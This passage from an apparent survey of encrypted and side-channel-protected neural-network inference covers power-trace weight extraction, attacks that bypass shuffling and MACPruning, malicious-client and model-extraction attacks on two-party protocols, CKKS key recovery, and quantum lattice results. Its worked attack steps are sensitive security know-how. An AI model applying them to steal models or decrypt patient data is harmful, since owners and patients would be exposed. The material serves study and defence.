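The repaired routine is 3.38 times slower than the original for a layer with 1,000 inputs. But shuffling takes little time compared with the multiplications, so the whole network slows down by 0.49 percent with 1,000 neurons per layer, or 4 percent with 100. The overhead compared with a network that doesn't shuffle is 4 to 10 percent. The secret numbers take up two arrays, each about as long as the largest layer.

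On an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller, Puškáč and colleagues needed a few hundred traces to recover a weight from an unprotected network with layers of seven, five, four and three neurons. With the repaired shuffling, they recovered only the weight's sign from 50,000 traces. This is a fairly weak test, because attackers can record far more traces, up to 20 million on the Jetson Nano.

The team also didn't try the division attack on the repaired routine. They argue that, for a layer of 20 inputs, an attacker would have to try about 2^45 combinations of secret numbers, which assumes that the attacker has to guess all the numbers together. But the first swap alone determines which multiplication comes last, and that swap depends on a single secret number with only eight possible values. An attacker who can read the remainders might therefore be able to test the secret numbers one at a time.

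### Skipping pixels at random

Another countermeasure, MACPruning, divides the pixels into important and unimportant ones and randomly skips some of the unimportant ones in the first layer. Skipping reduces computation. It also shifts the later multiplications to different times and changes the partial sums, so the attacker can't predict either. The network should lose little accuracy because the important pixels are always included.

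Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, found a way around it. The program runs slightly different instructions for an important pixel, an unimportant pixel that it uses and one that it skips. Each case leaves a recognisable pattern in the power trace. The attack has four steps:

1. Find the three patterns.
2. Use them to label every pixel in every trace.
3. Set the skipped pixels to zero in the list of known inputs, so that the predicted partial sums are correct.
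4. Cut out the multiplications for important pixels and join them together, so that each one is at the same place in every trace.

An ordinary correlation attack then works again.

The original software wasn't available, so the team wrote its own version for a Cortex-M4. The target was a small fully connected network whose first layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each. The team attacked seven weights per neuron, five of them important, with 50,000 traces. The ordinary attack recovered 3 of the 25 important weights, and the new one recovered 24. The new attack also recovered all ten unimportant weights, because the processor still leaked information about each weight while handling the next. For each weight, the team assumed the attacker already knew the earlier ones.

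According to Casalino and colleagues, using the same instructions for important and unimportant pixels wouldn't be enough. An attacker who can still tell when the program skips a pixel could identify the important ones, because the program never skips them. If it skips each unimportant pixel with a probability of one half, the chance of it processing a given one in 20 traces in a row is about one in a million. The team described this second attack but didn't test it. Both attacks are specific to MACPruning, so they don't rule out other defences based on approximate computation.

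### Can parallel hardware replace a countermeasure?

A fast accelerator has some natural protection because it runs many multipliers at once, and a power trace shows only their combined power use. Brosch and colleagues measured how much this helps in fully connected layers, where all the multipliers receive the same input but use different weights.

In simulations without measurement noise, the correct weight stopped giving the highest correlation when more than about 15 multipliers ran in parallel. On an FPGA, recovering weights from a single multiplier took about 20,000 traces. The attack failed with eight or more multipliers, even when it used 100,000 traces.

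Collecting more traces might not have helped. Averaging removes ordinary noise, but the other multipliers respond to the same inputs as the target, so their power use correlates with the attacker's predictions. In the simulations, the correlation for the correct weight stopped falling at around 0.4 to 0.5, but some wrong weights matched the total power better. The attacker could model several multipliers together, but the number of guesses would soon become impractical, as it did in most layers on the Jetson Orin Nano.

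This protection takes no extra time or chip area, and it may be enough against an attacker who can measure only the whole chip's power use. It is much weaker if the attacker can open the device and hold a small probe over part of the chip. Brosch and colleagues estimate that, to succeed, such a probe would have to pick up four or fewer of their FPGA's multipliers, but they didn't test one. The attack on the Jetson Orin Nano recovered some weights despite the GPU's many threads, so parallelism alone doesn't guarantee that weights stay secret. The protection can also vary within a network, because a layer with few outputs may leave most of the multipliers idle.

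## Attacks on encrypted inference itself, 2020–2026

A server that computes on ciphertexts never holds the client's scan unencrypted, so a probe on its power supply can't recover the scan. Kun (2026) writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that unless someone breaks the encryption, the computer running the program doesn't get a single bit of information about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between. Huang and colleagues have a similar aim for Cheetah, that the parties should learn nothing beyond the prediction and what follows from it. Both guarantees depend on conditions, such as the client following the protocol and nobody being able to break the encryption.

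### A client that changes its shares

The two-party protocols from MiniONN to Jaguar assume semi-honest clients. In *MUSE* (2021), Ryan Lehmkuhl and colleagues argued that this is unrealistic, because a reputable company may run the server but its thousands of clients could be anyone. They presented an attack in which a malicious client recovers all the model's weights. Xu, Han and colleagues reported in *SIMC 2.0* (2022) that this attack needs far fewer queries than the best attacks that use only ordinary predictions.

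The weakness is that the client enters its own shares into each garbled circuit, and nothing forces it to enter the right ones. Suppose an intermediate value in a network running under DELPHI is 8, and the client and server hold shares of 60 and 48, which add to 8 modulo 100. If the client enters 30 instead of 60, the circuit gets 78, which represents −22, so the ReLU returns 0. Actual values are small compared with the modulus, so a client can make any ReLU return 0 without knowing its input.

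The circuit then subtracts the client's random number for the next layer. This number is 40, but the client enters 39, so the server receives 0 − 39 = 61 (modulo 100) instead of 60. As in the earlier DELPHI example, the server's next weight is 3 and its own random number is 25, so it computes 3 × 61 + 25 = 208, which reduces to 8. The client already has 3 × 40 − 25 = 95 from the preparation. The two shares add up to 103, which reduces to the secret weight, 3.

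The client has in effect fed a 1 into a layer it should not be able to reach. If this is the last layer, the client sees the result directly and can recover the weights one input at a time. It can then move back a layer. To get past a ReLU, it adds a large positive number to its share so that the ReLU leaves the sum unchanged, then subtracts the number through the next mask. A last layer with ten outputs reveals only ten combinations of the previous layer's values, so the client keeps at most ten of that layer's neurons active at a time.

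Cheetah has no garbled circuits, but its client encrypts its own share at the start of each linear layer and could add the 1 there. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because the client does nothing between sending the image and receiving the answer.

MUSE prevents the attack with authenticated shares. The server picks a secret number α, and for every value t the parties hold shares of αt as well as of t. Suppose they work modulo 101, with α = 23 and t = 8. Then αt is 184, which reduces to 83. If the client adds 1 to its share of t, the value becomes 9, and the shares of αt should add up to 23 × 9 = 207, which reduces to 5. They still add up to 83, so the check fails. To pass it, the client would have to add 23 to its share of αt, but it doesn't know α. With the 41-bit numbers that DELPHI uses, a guess would succeed about once in two trillion attempts.

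According to Xu and colleagues, this protection means that MUSE requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as DELPHI, with almost 99 percent of the communication in the non-linear layers. Each ReLU needs 190κλ + 232κ² bits in addition to the garbled circuit, where κ is the length of the numbers and λ is the security level. With κ = 41 and λ = 128, this is 173 kilobytes per ReLU, or about 33 gigabytes for the 188,416 ReLUs of ResNet-20.

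SIMC (2022) reduced this term to 4κλ + 6κ² bits, or 3.9 kilobytes per ReLU and 0.7 gigabytes for the network. Its garbled circuits output only bits, which the parties turn into shares of αt outside the circuit. This avoids most of the multiplications that MUSE did inside the circuit. Overall, SIMC was at least four times faster than MUSE.

SIMC 2.0 uses the circuit only to find the sign of t, as in Circa, and multiplies the sign by t in a lighter protocol. This shrinks the circuit by about two-thirds. Xu and colleagues also avoid many rotations of encrypted data in the linear layers by having each party rotate its own unencrypted share, which works because rotating both shares rotates their sum. Linear layers ran up to 17.4 times faster than in SIMC, and whole networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet ran 2.3 to 4.3 times faster.

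If these ratios can be multiplied, inference with protection against malicious clients now takes about as long as DELPHI did without it. But DELPHI is a slow baseline, and Cheetah is over ten times faster on ResNet-32.

### Weights from ordinary answers

A client can also try to extract the network while following the protocol. Authenticated shares don't prevent this, because the attack uses only correct predictions. It relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a ReLU switches on or off.

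Suppose the network has two inputs and computes

f(x, y) = 2 · ReLU(3x + y − 6) + ReLU(x − y + 4).

The client knows only that the network has this general form. The client keeps y at 0, tries x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gets 5, 6, 13 and 20. The slope changes from 1 to 7 at x = 2, so a ReLU must switch on there. The client then keeps x at 2, tries y = −1, 0 and 1, and gets 7, 6 and 7, so the slope in y changes from −1 to 1.

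The changes in slope are 6 and 2. The other ReLU stays on, so its slope is the same on both sides and cancels out. The ratio of 6 to 2 matches the secret weights, 3 and 1. The neuron's sum must be zero at the kink, so a neuron with weights 3 and 1 has a bias of −6. The client can't distinguish this neuron from one with weights 6 and 2, a bias of −12 and half the output weight, but it doesn't need to, because both compute the same function.

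ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have the same change in slope at z = 0, so the kink doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. A layer of 256 neurons therefore has 2^256 possible combinations of signs, and the client needs the right one before it can calculate the next layer's inputs.

In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov extracted an MNIST network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. For deep networks, their method still had to search for the signs of the weights. In 2024, Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced that search with calculations that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. A year later, a group that included Carlini and Adi Shamir recovered nearly a million parameters from another CIFAR-10 network that returned only the predicted class,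 without scores. Withholding scores therefore makes extraction harder but can't be relied on to prevent it.

These networks were fully connected. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and many more layers, and the attacks would also have to handle its convolutions and max pooling. Nobody has exactly extracted a network of that kind from its outputs alone.

Encryption hinders the attacker somewhat. If each of the three million queries needed as much time and communication as GAZELLE's prediction on its MNIST network with ReLU and max pooling, they would take four weeks and use over 200 terabytes of traffic. The low-precision integers in these protocols also obscure small changes in slope. But encryption removes one of the server's defences, because a server that sees only ciphertexts can count queries but cannot check them for strange images, such as long series that differ in a single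 pixel.

### Weights in the noise

The noise in a returned ciphertext can reveal weights more directly, because the server multiplies the noise along with the message. Suppose a simplified scheme stores messages in steps of 1,000. The client encrypts 7 as 7,000 plus a noise of 2, which it can find using its key. The server multiplies by its weight, 5, to get 35,010, then adds a mask of 40 steps to get 75,010.

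The client decrypts this and rounds it to 75, its proper share of the result. But it can also read the 10 that rounding discards, because the mask hides only the message and not the noise. The client's own noise was 2, so the weight is 10 / 2 = 5. In a real layer, the noise in each output is a sum of many weights multiplied by errors the client knows, and with enough of these sums it can solve for the weights.

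Noise flooding hides the product by adding much more noise. If the server adds a random number between −400 and 400, a weight of 5 gives a remainder between −390 and 410, and a weight of 6 gives one between −388 and 412. A client can now learn little about the weight from a single remainder, but can average the random part away by repeating the query. Protocols therefore use flooding noise much larger than the original noise, often by a factor of around 2^40. The ciphertext then needs about 40 more bits, which can mean longer polynomials and slower arithmetic.

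Huang and colleagues avoid this in Cheetah by drawing the mask from the ciphertext's entire range instead of from whole steps. In the example, the server might add 40,613 to 35,010 and send 75,623. The client rounds this to 76 and the server rounds −40.613 to −41, so the shares still add up to 35. The remainder is now as random as the mask, so it gives the client no information about the weight.

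The shares are sometimes off by one. With a mask of 40,495, the client gets 75.505, which rounds to 76, while the server keeps −40, so the result is 36. Errors of this size rarely matter in a neural network. The method works only because the client is supposed to receive a share. At the end of a fully homomorphic computation, the client needs the answer itself, so the server can't hide it with a random mask and must instead clean the ciphertext by flooding or another method.

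### Sharing a CKKS result

In CKKS, the noise can also reveal the client's key. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed this in 2021 with an attack that needs only ciphertexts and their decrypted results.

Suppose the scheme works modulo 101, the secret key s is 7, and a ciphertext consists of a = 13 and b = 31. Decryption computes b + as = 31 + 91 = 122, or 21. The original message was 20 and the noise was 1, which CKKS leaves in the result. Anyone who has the ciphertext and learns this result can write

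31 + 13s = 21,

so 13s is −10, which is 91 modulo 101, and s is 7. In real ciphertexts s is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, but one decrypted polynomial also provides thousands of equations.

BFV is safe from this calculation because it rounds the result to 20. The attacker then has 31 + 13s = 20 + e, with an unknown error e. In an example this small, the attacker could easily try a few values of e, but with thousands of unknown errors this is the ring-LWE problem on which the encryption is based.

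A hospital that decrypts a diagnosis is at risk only if it shares the exact scores, for example by sending them to the company that runs the server to complain about a poor prediction. The company has the matching ciphertext, so it could calculate the key and decrypt every scan that the hospital encrypted with that key. Li and Micciancio recovered keys in practice from the main open-source CKKS libraries of the time.

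The remedy is to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it, which makes the result somewhat less precise. The added noise has to be large enough to hide the largest noise the computation could have produced. In 2024, Qian Guo and colleagues recovered keys from implementations that had added only enough to hide typical noise. A client that needs only the name of the winning class can share that and keep the scores private.

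### Power traces of the encryption

In 2022, Aydin Aysu's group, which also worked on MaskedNet and BoMaNet, published RevEAL, the first power attack on homomorphic encryption software. It targets the client as it encrypts data with an older version of Microsoft's SEAL library. That version drew a random error for each coefficient and ran slightly different instructions depending on whether the error was positive, negative or zero. On a processor built from an FPGA, a single power trace revealed the errors' signs and much about their sizes. An attacker could then use standard lattice methods to find the remaining values and decrypt the message.

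The attack needed only one trace, which is significant because the errors are new in each run, so averaging over many runs wouldn't help an attacker. Microsoft had already changed the vulnerable routine in later versions, but the group then attacked secret key generation in newer ones.

The threat is mostly to the client's own device. An attacker who can attach a probe there may find it easier to target the unencrypted scan. The server handles the client's data only in encrypted form, but the model weights it uses are usually unencrypted. If the server skips zero weights, as systems with pruned networks do, its running time depends on how many weights are zero.

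### Whether the server ran the right network

Encryption hides the scan from the server but doesn't prove that the server used it. A server can multiply the encrypted scan by zero and add arbitrary numbers. The hospital would then decrypt a normal-looking set of scores and couldn't tell that they were unrelated to its patient. A company might also save money by running a smaller network than the one it advertised.

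The hospital could mix in test images for which it knows the advertised network's answers. The server can't recognise encrypted tests, so it can't treat them differently. If a cheaper network gives a different answer for 5 percent of images, 60 tests would expose it with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

Tests don't help against a server that cheats on only a few images. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would help, but producing one for a deep encrypted network would make an already slow method much slower. Some protocols with three or four servers can detect one cheating server, and an enclave can attest which program it is running if nobody has stolen its attestation key.

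A malicious server can also threaten the client's privacy. In DELPHI, the server makes the garbled circuits, and the client can't see what they compute. If the server left out the step that subtracts the client's random number, it would receive the unmasked intermediate values. MUSE, SIMC and SIMC 2.0 don't protect against this because they assume a semi-honest server.

Fully homomorphic encryption has a related weakness. A server could compute a function that returns the correct diagnosis if a certain pixel is dark and nonsense if it is bright. If the client asks for a repeat, the server learns something about that pixel. The client can prevent this by never letting the server know whether an answer made sense, which may be difficult for a paying customer.

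### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

BFV and CKKS also depend on the assumption that nobody can solve ring-LWE efficiently. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics of lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie this problem. One contains a quantum algorithm that exploits the algebraic structure of some of these lattices. Ring-LWE has such structure because it works with polynomials, which also make its ciphertexts compact. Plain LWE lacks it because it uses unrelated random vectors.

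CIRG, the panel of cryptographers that assessed the work, gives the running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the degree of the polynomials, k is the number of polynomial components and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly than an exponential function. If everything else stayed the same, doubling n from 32,768 to 65,536 would double the exponent of an attack that takes time exponential in n. The exponent of the new attack grows with the square of log n, so it would rise by only (16/15)², or 14 percent.

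Homomorphic encryption seems more exposed to the new algorithm than are the encryption standards that most news coverage discussed. ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging keys, keeps n at 256 and adds components to increase security. BFV and CKKS normally use a single component and increase n instead, and the algorithm gains most when n increases. They also use polynomials modulo Xⁿ + 1, with n a power of two, which is the family the algorithm is designed for.

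It is less certain whether the new algorithm works against the settings used in practice. CIRG writes that the result covers "some versions" of ring-LWE and names neither BFV nor CKKS. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that the size of the modulus, the errors and the number of components strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. He also describes the degrees required for the attack as extremely large compared with the 256 to 1,024 in US standards. Homomorphic encryption uses larger degrees, from 4,096 to 131,072, but these may still be too small for the new algorithm to beat older attacks.

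Before the papers were out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that ring-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He shifted his emphasis as details emerged, pointing out in a later update, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the number of components. He added that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve this.

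For now the attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Three reviewers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the machine would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of GAZELLE's designers, told NPR that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. These estimates don't cover BFV or CKKS, but nothing in the assessments suggests that an attack on them is close.

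CIRG expects the algorithm to improve. Someone could store encrypted scans today and decrypt them decades later, when the images may still be sensitive. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the findings lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote up with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, describes a separate line of attack that needs no quantum computer. The method targets ring-LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones. It builds on the mathematics behind OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The paper also extends the method to other secrets, which matters because homomorphic encryption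 commonly uses −1, 0 and 1. It does not claim a practical attack, and the method would become useful only at astronomically large sizes.

### What a different scheme would cost

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called the quantum result "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious", according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*. He thinks it affects BFV and CKKS in principle but not GSW, a very inefficient homomorphic scheme that can run on plain LWE. Switching to TFHE wouldn't easily avoid the problem, because TFHE encrypts its small numbers with plain LWE but its bootstrapping keys normally depend on ring-LWE.

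Giving up ring-LWE would greatly reduce efficiency. A ring-LWE ciphertext with n = 4,096 holds 4,096 values in two polynomials, which together contain 8,192 numbers. Plain LWE needs a vector of about 4,097 numbers for each value. At eight bytes per number, the 16,384 input values of the example convolution take up 0.26 megabytes with ring-LWE and 537 megabytes with plain LWE. GSW takes up even more space because it uses a matrix for each value. The server would also lose the fast polynomial multiplication and packing that nearly all systems since LoLa depend on.

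Buterin wants researchers to develop other foundations, at least as a backup. He suggested obfuscating a program by hiding its logic gates inside an object of about a gigabyte, but this method is far from ready for neural networks.

Protocols that split the data have more ways to avoid lattice encryption. Three-server systems based on replicated secret sharing multiply without it. Two-party systems can instead use CrypTFlow2's convolutions by oblivious transfer, which require more communication. However, oblivious transfer often starts from elliptic-curve cryptography, which would also need replacing because a large quantum computer could break it with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs.

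## Why the same small networks serve as test cases

Most of the running times and trace counts in this field come from about ten networks. The CryptoNets network for MNIST digits and MiniONN's network for CIFAR-10 each began as an example in one paper, and later groups reran them for comparison. ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 come from a family that image-recognition researchers designed in 2015 to study very deep networks. VGG-16 is slightly older and has many more channels. SqueezeNet and ResNet-50 classify ImageNet photographs and are usually the largest networks in a test. Side-channel researchers mostly attack perceptrons, which have only fully connected layers, and small networks in the style of LeNet.

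In the following table, activations are ReLUs or the functions that replace them, and depth is the number of layers with weights on the longest path through the network.

| Network | Input size | Weights | Activations | Depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Batina and colleagues' MNIST perceptron | 28×28 | 279,000 | 800 | 5 |
| CryptoNets, linear layers merged | 28×28 | 86,000 | 945 | 3 |
| LeNet-5, common version | 28×28 | 61,000 | 6,508 | 5 |
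| MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network | 32×32 | 165,000 | 173,056 | 8 |
| ResNet-20 | 32×32 | 270,000 | 188,416 | 20 |
| VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 33.6 million | 284,672 | 16 |
| ResNet-32 | 32×32 | 460,000 | 303,104 | 32 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 224×224 | 1.2 million | 2.6 million | 18 |
| ResNet-50 | 224×224 | 25.5 million | 9.6 million | 50 |

Whether one of these networks counts as small depends on the method. VGG-16 has over 70 times as many weights as ResNet-32 but slightly fewer ReLUs, and a protocol that uses garbled circuits runs it slightly faster. Ghodsi and colleagues timed DELPHI on both networks and on ResNet-18, each at two image sizes, and all six combinations took between 19 and 21 microseconds per ReLU. Depth matters more under fully homomorphic encryption, because a deeper network needs more bootstraps.

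### Why researchers keep choosing them

The early protocols couldn't run larger networks. Ghodsi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most earlier work used small images because ImageNet required too many resources. Garimella and colleagues gave the same explanation, citing the size of the garbled circuits.

An encrypted version of a well-known network is also easier to check, because the unencrypted network's accuracy has already been measured on thousands of images. A group can run a few images under encryption and see whether the predictions match those of the unencrypted network. Lee, Kang and colleagues needed only 75 images for this comparison. Measuring the encrypted network's accuracy to within one percentage point would have taken about 3,250 images, or 18 months of computing.

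ResNet-20 also fits CKKS well. Its largest layers have 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 values, exactly the number of slots in a ciphertext whose polynomials have 2^15 coefficients. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) used this ciphertext size for ResNet-20 in *FHEON*, a framework for building encrypted networks. They also point out that most optimisations for encrypted CNNs centre on this network. Li and colleagues were still using it in October 2026.

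In side-channel work, the network has to fit on the chip. The ATmega328P that Batina and colleagues attacked has 32 kilobytes of program memory and 2 kilobytes of working memory, while ResNet-20's weights take up about 270 kilobytes even at one byte each. A simple microcontroller also does its multiplications one after another, so researchers can find each one in the trace. They loaded the weights themselves, so they can check every weight they recover, which is quick for a perceptron with a few dozen weights.

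Small networks also keep the traces short. BoMaNet's test needed 28 terabytes for two million traces of a perceptron that ran for 2.94 million cycles. ResNet-20 needs 40.6 million multiplications, so on a similar design with one operation per cycle, the same test would take about 14 times as long and fill nearly 400 terabytes.

### What changes with larger images

A 224×224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 image, so every convolutional layer of the same network has about 49 times as many activations. Ghodsi and colleagues' counts closely follow this rule. Going from 32×32 to 64×64 pixels exactly quadrupled ResNet-18's ReLUs, from 557,000 to 2.23 million. VGG-16's ReLUs increased by a factor of 3.9, because 8,192 of them are in fully connected layers, which don't grow with the image.

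Networks designed for ImageNet avoid much of this growth by shrinking the image in their first layers. In ResNet-18, this reduces the number of ReLUs by a factor of more than ten. Multiplying a CIFAR-10 result by 49 can therefore give a badly wrong estimate, and a reliable one requires counting the activations layer by layer.

The fit between layers and ciphertexts also disappears, since the output of ResNet-50's first convolution alone fills dozens of ciphertexts. Larger images even increase the space that the weights take up, although their number stays the same. *HyPHEN* (2023) explains that the server has to copy each weight into one slot for every pixel of the channel. A layer with c input channels, d output channels, k×k kernels and images of w×h pixels therefore needs

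w · h · k² · c · d slots.

In the example convolution, which is also a layer of ResNet-20, the 2,304 weights take up 2,359,296 slots. In HyPHEN's tests, networks for CIFAR-10 fitted into a GPU's memory, but the encoded weights of ResNet-18 for 224×224 images needed 364.8 gigabytes. HyPHEN reduces this by cutting the image into horizontal bands, so the copies of a weight only have to cover one band. *High-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks on Homomorphically Encrypted Data via Sharding Ciphertexts* reports running small ResNets on a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory and ResNet-50 on a server with 800 gigabytes.

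Speeding up one part of the computation may not help much on a large network. Garimella and colleagues cite a chip design called Cheetah, unrelated to the protocol of that name. Its designers reported 198 milliseconds for the homomorphic encryption in ResNet-50 but left out the ReLUs. Including the network's 9.6 million ReLUs raises the total to 215 seconds, assuming 83 microseconds and 2.05 kilobytes per garbled ReLU, four threads and a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

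MNIST is a poor test of polynomial activations because networks that use them can do well on its digits and still lose accuracy on photographs. The digits are so easy to classify that a linear classifier, with no activation function, gets about 92 percent of them right.

Trace counts from one kind of chip don't apply to another either. Attacks took about a thousand traces on an 8-bit microcontroller but up to 20 million on the Jetson Nano. Brosch and colleagues' study of parallel multipliers suggests that the same attack may not work on some accelerators.

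### A pneumonia test that counts the client's work

Most papers on encrypted networks report accuracy and the server's running time but little about the client. In 2026, Yanez and Yadav proposed a seven-item checklist to make such reports more complete. Machado and Idalino's *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Homomorphic Encryption*, presented at a Brazilian security conference the same year, describes a test that covers all seven items.

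Machado and Idalino found gaps in every earlier benchmark they examined. Rovida and Leporati, for example, reported running time and memory but no client times or traffic. The HyPHEN paper gives no client times, energy use or explicit threat model. A 2022 study of encrypted action recognition measured encryption and decryption on the client, as well as ciphertext sizes, but not energy. Machado and Idalino acknowledge that these papers had a different purpose, since most of them set out to present a faster method.

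The network classifies 28×28 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST by whether they show pneumonia. It has five convolutions, replaces ReLU with polynomials of degree 27, and bootstraps six times. The server was a 12-core workstation, and the client was either a laptop or a Raspberry Pi 3, a single-board computer with 1 GB of memory.

| Item on the checklist | Result |
|---|---|
| Client's work | 0.22 seconds per image on the laptop, 3.60 on the Raspberry Pi |
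| Communication | 23 gigabytes of keys once, then 30.4 megabytes per image |
| Server's work | 88.0 seconds per image, 55.5 percent of it for convolutions and 34.2 percent for bootstrapping |
| Ciphertext expansion and packing | 1,024 bytes become 27.3 megabytes, with all channels in one ciphertext |
| Energy on a small device | 12.7 joules per image on the Raspberry Pi |
| Security level and parameters | At least 128 bits, 32,768 slots, 25 levels |
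| Threat model | Semi-honest server, trusted client, public architecture |

The keys are the client's main problem. Sending them takes about 31 minutes at 100 megabits per second, or three minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The client can reuse them, but sending them once takes as much traffic as sending about 750 images. Generating the bootstrapping keys takes up to 13.86 gibibytes of memory, so the Raspberry Pi can't do it. The client needs a second, larger computer to generate them, and has to move the secret key safely between the two devices.

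Machado and Idalino conclude that these keys are a greater obstacle than the inference itself. That is plausible for a network this small, which takes a minute and a half per image, but it wouldn't be true of Orion's ResNet-50, which takes nearly nine hours. Even the small network needs about 30 gibibytes of server memory per request, so a clinic with several X-ray rooms would soon need more than one workstation.

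Machado and Idalino ran all 624 test images under encryption, and every prediction matched that of the same network without encryption, which is strong evidence that encryption did not reduce accuracy. Replacing ReLU had already changed three predictions, lowering accuracy from 85.42 to 84.94 percent. The network is still far from ready for a hospital because, although it found 388 of the 390 pneumonia cases, it also flagged 92 of the 234 healthy patients. Real chest X-rays have millions of pixels, but the researchers again chose a size that suits the encryption. After padding to 32×32 pixels, the 32 channels of the first layers fill all 32,768 slots.

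### Shared benchmarks

Running times on the same network aren't necessarily comparable. Orion ran LeNet in 2.93 seconds and FHEON ran LeNet-5 in 13 seconds, while Machado and Idalino list 740 seconds for a system called UniHENN. The computers and numbers of threads differ. The networks also differ, since Orion's version uses squaring as its activation function and FHEON's approximates ReLU.

FHEON took 403 seconds and 20.4 gigabytes of memory to run ResNet-20, while Njungle and colleagues quote 331 seconds and 15.1 gigabytes for Rovida and Leporati's system. In the same paper, Njungle and colleagues write that FHEON outperforms all earlier systems in both time and memory, which can be true only if the older system does worse on the computer they used.

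In 2018, Chou and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by counting operations instead of seconds. They counted additions and multiplications, both between two ciphertexts and between a ciphertext and an unencrypted number. These counts don't depend on the computer, but they leave out rotations and bootstrapping, which take most of the time in many later systems. They also don't account for ciphertext size, although the same operation takes longer on a larger ciphertext.

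Another solution is for everyone to run the same task under the same rules. *SoK* (2023) used standardized benchmarks to compare encryption libraries. A newer suite, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as community-driven, covers complete applications, including inference. Alexandru, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2026), in *A New FHE Benchmarking Suite*, explain that potential users had no common basis for comparison because existing figures applied to single libraries, isolated operations or particular papers.

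The suite fixes the task, a minimum security level of 128 bits, and the measuring software, which records running time, memory, storage, communication and accuracy. For entries that use only ordinary processors, the organisers recommend cloud machines with 96 virtual processors of one Intel generation. Participants who use accelerators must name the hardware. The listed measurements don't include energy, which is on Yanez and Yadav's checklist.

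The inference task is again MNIST. FHE Benchmarking's *ML Inference Workload* lets participants choose their own network and classify one image or a batch of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Accuracy on a batch must be at least 90 percent. The linear classifier mentioned above would pass, so an entry could meet this requirement without computing any activation functions under encryption. The rules also allow the client to process the image before encrypting it, which could make entries hard to compare if some clients do much more processing than others. Alexandru and colleagues plan to add CIFAR-10 next, followed by ResNet-50 and eventually the language model BERT.
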